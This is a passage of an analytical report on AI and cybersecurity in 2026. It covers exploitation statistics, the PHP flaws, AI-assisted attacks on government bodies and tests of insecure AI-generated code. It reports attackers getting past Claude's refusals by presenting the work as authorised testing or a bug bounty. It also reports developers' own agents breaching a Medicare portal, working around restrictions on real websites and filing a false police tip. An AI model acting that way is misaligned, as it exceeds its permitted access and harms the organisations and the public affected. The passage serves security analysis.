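The share of flaws that attackers used within the first month hardly changed (38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in 2026), so the drop in the median may not mean that they are speeding up. Fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. With so many new flaws being published, attackers may simply have had a larger choice of recent ones.

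The share that attackers had used by the day of the record shows no clear trend either. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024, compared with 29% for 2025, so 2025 may have been an unusual year. Both shares are far below the 70% in Mandiant's 2023 sample, partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws. Limiting the 2025 list to flaws that attackers first used within a year of the record raises its share to 45%, which closes less than half of the gap.

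Old flaws deserve more attention than they get in the debate about speed. In both periods, about a third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list had been public for more than a year before anyone saw them used in an attack. An agency three years behind on its patches is exposed to any of these flaws that became public in that time, if it runs the affected products.

VulnCheck also followed 1,061 flaws whose discovery involved AI and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records in the same half-year was similar, at 1.4%. VulnCheck concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been real but modest, and overhyped. However, its data end in June 2026, when many of these flaws had been public for only a few months.

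Lbath and colleagues face a similar limit. They measured time to exploit only for records published up to mid-July 2026, so that every flaw had at least 104 days for attacks to become known. Both data sets therefore stop before the August release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, and before the rise in attacks that security agencies reported that autumn.

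### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two flaws. Either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 for each. About 70% of websites use PHP, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

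The history of one of them, CVE-2026-109618, goes back to an outside security audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, relays the PHP Foundation's explanation for the delay in fixing it. Every possible fix risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy with other work. The security team decides by consensus, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

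In August 2026, AI companies warned of both flaws in an outside review. OpenAI says the security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). Lbath and colleagues note that three parties in all reported the same flaw within six weeks. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, but couldn't tell whether it would have worked on a real system.

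The last days were disorderly. The PHP Foundation published information earlier than planned, and *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the researchers as stumbling across the finish line. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. US agencies urged everyone to install the fixes, according to *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

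OpenAI says that AI found the problem before attackers did, and Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls it one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. But auditors had pointed to the older flaw two years earlier, so they deserve at least part of the credit for that one. The developers had not agreed on a fix, and they had no reason to hurry until AI seemingly gave them one.

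Other people rediscover an estimated 5.7% of privately held zero-days within a year, which implies that the chance of rediscovery within six weeks is well under 1%. Two further reports in that time would be very unlikely if that estimate still held. But one famous case is not enough to replace the estimate, because people rarely hear about the many flaws that only one person finds. The three parties also may not have worked independently. They could have used similar models or followed hints from an issue that PHP's developers had been discussing since 2024.

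The case also shows how much the statistics depend on the starting date. Time to fix for CVE-2026-109618 is about two years measured from the audit, but about two months, faster than the typical case, measured from the August alarm. Time to exploit is minus four days if Amazon's recording counts as an attack.

PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5. If older versions contain the same flaws, an agency still using an older version has to either upgrade its whole website to get the official fix or find someone else to patch the old version.

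### Whether old flaws will run out

Some security practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has reviewed all the existing code. Others, including Alex Gaynor in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), argue that repairing flaws one at a time will never make software safe. This is an old disagreement about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, terms that Lbath and colleagues trace to Bruce Schneier. Fixing 15 serious flaws would leave an attacker little to find in a program that had 20, but would make almost no difference in one that had 2,000.

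Earlier studies disagree about whether the rate of finding vulnerabilities falls as software ages. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear decline. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or wine*, found one in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had audited it for years. The most likely explanation is that flaws run out when a small team searches thoroughly and adds little new code, but few large products are developed that way.

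Lbath and colleagues see no sign in the 2026 records that flaws are running out, because the monthly count was still rising in October and decade-old flaws kept appearing. But counts would also rise early in a successful clean-up. Suppose a product contains 1,000 old flaws, and searchers find 5% of the remaining ones in the first year, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth as their tools improve. They report 50, 95, 171 and 274 flaws, so the count rises every year even though only 410 flaws are left at the end. If they find 40% again in the fifth year, the count drops to 164.

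A better test of how many flaws a program has is how often different searchers find the same ones. If searchers working independently keep finding the same flaws, the program probably has few. The PHP case fits this pattern, but searchers who use the same AI model may all examine the same parts of a program and leave the rest unexamined.

The number of flaws that can be found in a code base also depends on the tools used to search it, and newer tools can find flaws after older ones have stopped turning up many. On curl, AI tools seemed to be giving diminishing returns in October 2025, but a surge of genuine reports followed within six months. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and some fixes only partly remove old ones.

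If the optimists are right, the benefit will reach the software that people search for flaws and patch. Public records cover hardly any of the code that agencies commissioned for themselves, so a decline in recorded vulnerabilities would be little evidence that this code had become safer. Systems that cannot be patched may be worse off during the clean-up, because attackers can use each published fix for a decade-old flaw to find the same flaw in unpatched copies.

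## Reported AI-assisted attacks on governments

Public data on how fast attackers exploit new flaws end in mid-2026. Most of the attacks on governments that officials have blamed on AI came later, so the evidence about them is limited to individual cases and official alerts. Some cases include detailed records of what the AI did, while others rest on a sentence or two from a minister.

### Espionage, theft and stolen passwords

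Anthropic published the first detailed case in November 2025. Two months earlier, it had noticed a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told the model that it was doing authorised work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, mostly with publicly available security tools, while people made a few key decisions. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also hindered the operators by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic says government agencies were among the victims but does not name them, and security researchers complained that it published no technical traces they could use to check its account.

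In December 2025, an attacker began using Claude to steal Mexican government data. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that obtained the attacker's conversations with Claude, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that one unidentified person had exploited vulnerabilities in several agencies' systems. The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Claude objected at first, then complied after the attacker presented the work as part of a bug bounty. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. The conversations are unusually direct evidence of what Claude did, but they don't establish how much damage the attacker caused. The state of Jalisco and the national electoral institute, both on Gambit's list of victims, said they had found no break-in.

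According to GAO, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step, partly with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. GAO relies on industry reporting, and its description matches a campaign that Amazon disclosed that month. Amazon counted more than 600 compromised firewalls in over 55 countries. It said the attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls' software and tended to give up on well-protected networks. Neither account names a government victim, but a government office with a weak password on such a firewall would have been as exposed as any company, even if its software was new and well patched.

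In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably developed with AI. It bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for administering servers, so an attacker would also have needed a valid password. Google's evidence was the exploit's code, which had the textbook style and long explanations typical of a language model and included an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented a planned mass attack.

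*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that attacks had not risen comparably. A week later, Canada's cyber agency issued a statement about suspicious activity on public websites, including the Canadian government's. The reports behind the statement mentioned suspected AI agents.

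### ARTEX and the three-hour intrusion

Much of the alarm that autumn concerned ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework that its developer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers had been misusing it since at least August, and governments were among their targets. ARTEX has no built-in AI model, so its operator has to connect one. Attackers most often connected the copies they controlled to models from DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. Another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, had trailed the leaders in AISI's network tests, so attackers evidently did not think they needed the strongest model for this work.

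According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), people had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times by the time its developer withdrew it on 8 October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers and authorised testers also run the software, so the panel count is not a count of attackers.

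The most quoted figure about ARTEX is that some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI's alert and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026) both give this figure, but they are probably repeating one company's observation of one group, and so are not independent evidence for it. The Canadian bulletin applies the figure to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, and The Hacker News attributes it to a Microsoft report of 21 October. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, does write that Canadian officials had dealt with such incidents themselves. The intrusions that were this fast led to control of cloud systems, not of a mainframe.

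Another claim became stronger as it passed from one source to the next. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft said the group's AI agents had attempted to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The FBI writes that a compromise affecting customers of the software supplier ConnectWise "enabled access" to that many organisations' accounts.

The security firm CrowdStrike published one of the few counts of both targets and successful attacks. In October, a China-based group that it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, and planted malware at nine. That is less than 5%, although the attackers may have entered other networks without planting anything. A rate that low may still be enough for an attacker if each attempt takes few resources.

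### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, detected an attack on its internal systems on 22 October. Staff reportedly had trouble with payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The Commission confirmed the attack only on 19 November, after POLITICO had reported it. *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) describes it as the first AI-assisted attack the EU had reported.

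The Commission is firm that the attackers used AI. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, calling the campaign "AI-generated" and saying "this was done with AI tools". He did not name the tool, but an unnamed EU official told POLITICO that CERT-EU had identified ARTEX as the tool. That is plausible because ARTEX can leave its name in the traces of an attack, but neither the Commission nor CERT-EU has published those traces.

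The Commission has not disclosed how the attackers got in, what they were looking for or which steps the AI carried out. It found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand, but it notified "affected individuals", so it presumably thinks someone's data was at risk. Cameron (2026), in *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, reports that the Commission itself took several applications offline as a precaution. The length of the disruption therefore partly reflects this caution and can't be used to measure what the attackers achieved.

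The Commission had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one involving its cloud systems and one involving software from the company Ivanti. Officials have not linked the three incidents.

### Canada

Servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months by late November, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The agency did not know who was behind the activity and cautioned that the targeted organisations had not necessarily been breached.

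On 30 November the Canadian government's Office of the Chief Information Officer said it had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over the previous weeks and might take some public web pages offline while it installed patches. *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the intruders "appear to be using" AI tools. The office published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether they were.

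The foreign minister, Anita Anand, confirmed the same day that someone had breached NEXCOL, the web system for export controls. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry learned of the breach on 25 November, took the system offline and restored it by 28 November. Two days later, Anand directed officials to contact affected users. She said the ministry had uncovered the breach after detecting the wider activity, but the statement Markovic quotes does not mention AI. The government has therefore only loosely connected the breach to its claim that intruders with AI tools were in its networks.

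NEXCOL stands for New Export Controls Online. Anyone using the case as evidence about legacy systems would first have to find out what code NEXCOL runs.

### The UK Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the state pension and most working-age benefits in the UK. On the night of Thursday 26 November, it detected what it called an attempt to gain unauthorised access and took a range of services offline as a precaution, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Four days later, people still could not make or update claims online, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026).

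The British government's statements about the role of AI varied in confidence. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was confirming this. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI, and the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, said his department believed AI was involved. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether the AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

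Speed alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, because ordinary scanning and password-guessing programs also send requests far faster than a person can. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists more specific signs, including rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. Investigators may have seen such behaviour at the DWP, since Burnham referred to the nature of the activity as well as its speed.

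Pensions and benefits continued to go out on time. By 30 November, the department had found no evidence of lost customer data, although some of the affected systems held personal data. It has not said how the attackers tried to get in or whether old code was involved. Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and a quick review of every department's defences.

### US federal, state and local bodies

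CISA made the broadest official statement on 1 December, in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It said it had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It named ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples. Because CISA took part in the responses, its alert is better evidence than a summary of press reports.

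The alert also does not name victims or describe any damage, and a spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. As The Hacker News points out, the alert does not separate attempted break-ins from successful ones, so it cannot show how often the attackers succeeded.

On 5 December the FBI added that campaigns using AI had targeted government and law enforcement organisations since at least October. It identified no agencies and announced no arrests. Both American alerts use the term "super intelligence" to refer to ordinary AI. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order by the Trump administration requires the term.

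In the same weeks, many American government bodies disclosed breaches, including the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the federal courts and the FBI. Greig lists these breaches alongside CISA's alert, but neither Greig nor CISA attributes any of them to AI. Some may be among the numerous incidents CISA reported. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of that month's government and Microsoft outages to technical faults, so a few events that looked like attacks probably were not.

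The government cases differ in how much their sources have made public:

| Target | Basis given for saying that attackers used AI | Way in | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies, from December 2025 | The attacker's conversations with the model | Published in general terms | About 150 gigabytes of data, though some agencies deny a break-in |
| European Commission, October 2026 | The Commission's statement, and an unnamed official who named the tool | Not published | More than ten days of disruption |
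| Canadian federal networks, November 2026 | Officials' belief | Not published | One system breached, with no stated link to AI |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026 | Speed and nature of the activity | Not published | Online services down for days |
| US federal, state and local bodies, by November 2026 | CISA's own work on the incidents | Not published for any single case | Not published |

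### Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster

The agencies say little about individual attacks but agree on how the attacks generally work. According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, pursue more organisations at once and try more routes into each, but don't change the attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The Canadian agency also found no new techniques, and notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the operation.

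Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools AI agents used gave the agents no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Some attacks still caused downtime, and others gave the intruders a foothold for later activity, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

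On this account, AI lets attackers persist with little effort. A person who gets nowhere with a department's main website may lose interest, but an agent can go on to the supplier portal, the server behind a mobile app and a service left over from an old project. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding such neglected systems, including legacy services. The NCSC similarly says an agent can find forgotten digital keys in minutes, when they might once have gone unnoticed for years. Seven of GAO's 11 systems may have survived with known weaknesses because nobody looked closely, but agencies can no longer count on that.

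A "familiar" weakness can be either a known vulnerability, which usually has a patch, or a known type of mistake, called a weakness class. The alerts do not always make clear which is meant. The FBI's list of ways ARTEX users have entered systems includes programs that return a record without checking whether the person asking may see it, which is the mistake in the invented benefits site. This type of mistake is decades old, but if a contractor made it in code written for one agency, nobody may have known about that particular flaw before the attacker's agent found it. The agency could install every patch on the day of its release and still be breached through the flaw.

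The agencies' account also helps explain why time to exploit changed so little in the vulnerability records. That interval runs from when a flaw becomes public to when it is exploited. If an attacker breaks in through a flaw that has been public since 2023, and AI cuts the time needed to reach an administrator's account from three days to three hours, the victim has much less time to react, but time to exploit stays the same. The records also exclude attacks with stolen passwords. AI could therefore be making intrusions much faster and more numerous with little change in the published intervals.

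### Possible zero-days found by attackers' AI

A few reports suggest that some attackers have gone beyond familiar weaknesses. One is Google's case from May. In another, according to Greig, Amazon reported in late November that Chinese hackers had used the Cairn framework while breaching several universities in Asia and had allegedly discovered a zero-day in the process. The early attempt to exploit the PHP flaws, which Amazon recorded, is not evidence that the attacker used AI.

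These cases are too few and too uncertain to overturn the agencies' finding. In each, it is hardest to establish whether AI discovered the flaw or only helped a person exploit it, and no report names a government as the victim. Attackers also have little reason to spend time on a new flaw when they can get in with a leaked password.

There is no longer much doubt that AI can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so. Nobody knows how often attackers use AI this way, and investigations are likely to undercount it. Investigators can easily explain a break-in when they find a stolen password or a missing patch. If the intruders used an unknown flaw, the cause may stay unknown for months, or the victim may never notice the intrusion.

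The agencies' finding is therefore strongest for the many noisy, opportunistic attacks, which are the easiest to detect, and much weaker for attacks by a patient intelligence service on a single ministry. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects AI-assisted activity to become more targeted and harder to detect as the technology improves.

### Intrusions by the developers' own agents

AI agents have also entered government systems without an attacker directing them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

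Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one incident, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This required no break-in. Fortune reports that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

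These incidents have a different cause from the attacks. Nobody chose the Australian government as a victim, and better controls at the developer could have prevented the intrusion. Counting such cases as attacks would exaggerate what criminals and spies are doing. But an agent's origin makes little difference to whether it can get into an exposed system. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The developers' agents relied mostly on the same ordinary weaknesses that the agencies describe.

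The developers can also reconstruct what happened better than most victims, because they normally keep records of what the model wrote and which commands it ran, while a victim has only the traces left on its own machines. But the developers decide what to publish, and they have an interest in finding that the harm was small.

Former officials and security experts think such accidents could also happen in US federal networks, citing ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). An AI agent that an agency runs inside its network is already past the outer defences.

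### Rates, causes and unseen attacks

No government has published the number of AI-assisted attacks on its systems, the share that succeeded or a comparable figure from before 2026. Agencies that see many incidents have used the phrases "numerous" and "a marked rise", but no rate can be calculated from them. Greig reports that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. That increase covers all breaches, and it is unknown how much of it is due to AI.

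The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security linked about 46% of the AI-enabled offensive infrastructure it identified worldwide to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. These are shares of the servers that analysts could recognise, not shares of attacks. A tool that leaves its name behind will look more common than one that doesn't, and attackers who remove the name aren't counted.

It is also hard to tell how much difference AI made in a particular case. If an AI agent entered a department's systems through an unprotected administration page, a person with an ordinary scanner might have found the same page a week later, or might never have tried. To judge which is more likely, investigators would need to compare attacks by humans and AI agents on similar systems, and none of the agencies has published such a comparison. Official accounts may not help either, because a department that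 left a well-known weakness open has some reason to emphasise how advanced the attacker's tools were.

None of the autumn cases from Brussels, London or Ottawa shows whether the attackers entered through legacy code, recent custom code or AI-generated code. The attackers may not have exploited code at all, since a leaked password gives access to a new system as easily as an old one. The cases show that governments of all kinds are under attack, but provide almost no evidence about which kind of software is safer.

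It is unclear how many attacks go unnoticed. AI-assisted attacks are mostly noisy for now, so a well-monitored agency should catch many of them, and some agencies may mistake conventional automated scanning for AI. But the GovAssure reviewers found weak monitoring across British departments, and an organisation that doesn't keep or read its logs can miss attacks and so fail to report them. Australia's government learned of the Medicare intrusion about three months after it happened, when the company the intruder belonged to told it.

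## Security tests of AI-generated code

Incident reports contain almost no evidence about AI-generated code, so the most direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers have a model write all or part of a program and then check it for security flaws. The share of working programs with a flaw ranges from less than a tenth in one test to more than four-fifths in another, largely because the tasks were very different.

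### Why models write insecure code

A language model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in existing code, some of which is flawed. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that the model therefore produces the most likely continuation, which is not necessarily the safest.

Suppose a model is writing the code that fetches a letter on the invented benefits site. The variable `number` holds whatever the claimant's browser sent.

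```python
# 1. Unsafe: the input becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM letters WHERE number = '" + number + "'")

# 2. The input can no longer change the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM letters WHERE number = ?", (number,))

# 3. The letter must also belong to the person asking
db.execute("SELECT * FROM letters WHERE number = ? AND owner = ?",
           (number, current_user))
```

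If the browser sends 1042, versions 1 and 2 both return letter 1042. But if an attacker sends `0' OR '1'='1`, version 1 returns every letter, because the command now selects letters whose number is 0 or for which 1 equals 1, which is always true. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the command. Version 2 treats the whole string as a letter number, so the database finds no match.

Version 2 still lets any claimant read someone else's letter by sending that letter's number. A model can learn version 2 as a general pattern, but it will write version 3 only if it has been given the site's rule about who may see what, or guesses it. People who ask for a page that displays letters rarely state that rule.

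They also tend to judge the result by whether it works, and much of models' training uses the same standard. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Kimi K3 rewrote a service that imports uploaded data. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own, and the code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. But it used the standard loader for YAML, a text format for data. That loader lets an uploaded file create objects of the attacker's choice inside the program, and the code failed all four security tests. Two other models used the safe loader and passed all the tests.

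Models often recognise that code they wrote is vulnerable when asked to review it. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to review the security of 89 flawed programs that the same models had written, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This result probably overstates their skill, because every program was flawed and a model that labelled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

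### Scanners, attacks and proofs

Researchers score generated code in three main ways. The easiest is to run a scanner, which searches the code for known patterns such as the joined-up command in version 1. Scanners overcount flaws when they flag code that no attacker can reach, and undercount them when the mistake is something missing from the code. A scanner that doesn't know the site's rules has no basis for flagging version 2.

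Other researchers run the program in an isolated environment and attack it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but failed attacks show only that the program resists what the researchers thought to try. This method can also overcount flaws if a security test accepts only one particular fix when others are safe. Because a program that does nothing resists every attack, careful researchers count a program as a success only if it also works.

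The third method is formal proof, in which a program called a solver searches for an input that makes a calculation go wrong. For example, a C program might reserve memory for a list at four bytes per item. In 32-bit arithmetic, a request for 1,073,741,825 items produces a total too large to hold, which wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and writes far beyond them. The proof shows that the arithmetic can fail, but not that it would fail in practice. The program may never receive a number that large, and on a 64-bit machine the same multiplication usually wouldn't wrap. A solver also can't prove that a permission check is missing unless someone first writes down the rule that requires it.

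The results of a security test can depend more on the method than on the code. In a comparison by Blain and Noiseux, six standard tools missed 88 of 90 flaws that a solver had proved. But the comparison included only flaws that the researchers' own product could prove, and the standard tools did not check for mistakes in memory arithmetic. The result shows that a scan can report no flaws and still miss a whole type of flaw. It does not show how well the tools catch SQL injection.

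AI reviewers are even less reliable. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked Claude Code to list up to five vulnerabilities in each of nine scripts written by three chatbots. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. They concluded that the chatbots were about equally risky, but the five-vulnerability limit would hide most differences between them because every script reached it.

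### Tests on short programs

In the best-known early test, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then in preview, 89 unfinished programs. It produced 1,689 usable completions, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The researchers raised that share by writing tasks where an obvious answer might contain a dangerous flaw. The share also leaves out some flaws, because they checked each program only for the one weakness class its task was about. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 replication that found flaws in about 27% of Copilot's code.

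The 2025 benchmark BaxBench tests models on a larger task, writing a complete backend (the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests). Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, and the testers attack each finished program. According to the summary in Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), about half of the backends that worked were exploitable.

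The figure the press cites most often comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported security flaws in 45% of results when more than 100 models attempted 80 short tasks. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the failure rate at 44%. The best of the 11 newly tested models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the tasks, and six of the 11 failed 47% to 50%. Models passed 63% of the tasks in Python and 30% in Java.

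Veracode tests bare models, which cannot run their code or read the rest of a project as an agent can. Its 44% figure is an average over four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, so it would change slowly even if the newest models had improved a lot. The low scores of most of the 11 new models are better evidence of stagnation than the unchanged average.

Blain and Noiseux asked seven models, mostly cheap or older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, for 500 short programs each. They found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. They had formal proof of a vulnerability in 1,055 programs, about 30% of the total, and identified the others by pattern matching, the method they criticise in other tools. Their prompts included many requests for C functions that handle lists of unknown length. In the integer arithmetic category, 87% of the programs were flawed, compared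 with 25% for cryptography. An agency that writes in a memory-safe language would avoid the memory corruption that such arithmetic mistakes cause in C.

### Tests on whole projects

Most professional programming work is changing existing software. *SecRepoBench* (2025) tests this by giving a coding agent 318 gaps in real C and C++ projects to fill with code that both works and is secure.

The SusVibes benchmark, introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), uses larger changes to Python projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues collected 186 features that human programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired. They removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again and ran hidden tests of whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. The best agent, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the features but working and secure code for only 11.8%, so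 nearly four-fifths of its working solutions were insecure.

One of those solutions was a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. It rejected some logins immediately instead of after the usual delay, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the responses. Ordinary functional tests would not detect the difference.

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities and turned each into three tasks, which were filling in a function, writing whole files and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions describe what the code must do but never mention security. Six leading agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model for general use, did best on security, with 25.1% of its results both working and secure. It produced working, secure code in all three tasks for only about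 12% of the vulnerabilities, so one secure result is little evidence that a model can avoid the same vulnerability in other tasks.

Results varied greatly with the type of flaw. Across the six models, 34% of results on memory safety tasks both worked and were secure, compared with 24% on injection, 18% on access control and less than 1% on information exposure. Careful programmers routinely check the bounds of a list, but nothing in the code indicates which data a response should withhold. The results for access control and information exposure are the most worrying for governments, because their administrative systems depend on rules about who may see which record.

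Code written for the larger tasks was at least as secure as code written for the small ones, and for some models it was more secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and recreate the original mistake, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own design. If so, adding AI-generated features to a badly designed old system could be riskier than the overall scores indicate, though nobody has tested this on a legacy system.

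Every task in both benchmarks is based on code where a programmer is known to have made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest of the public cases, so the low scores don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-generated code is vulnerable. The original human code would score zero, because each task was included on the basis of that code's failure. None of the tests in this section included people doing the same work under the same conditions, so they can't show whether an agency would get safer code from its staff or contractors. The scores are also for the agent's first submission, before any review that an agency might require.

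Agents do far better on other tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of its attempts at 48 tasks. The difference between 25% and 87% is probably due more to the tasks than to the models.

### Whether newer models write safer code

SusVibes is the best source on change over time because the security company Endor Labs has kept testing new agents on the SusVibes tasks. The first row below comes from Zhao and colleagues, the second from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the third from Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

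| Date | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

The share of working solutions that contain the flaw fell from 79% to 57% on these tasks. But functionality improved before security did, so an agency that accepted every working solution would have ended up with more flawed features in September 2026 than in December 2025. These flaws do more harm than visible failures because the vulnerable code passes every functional test.

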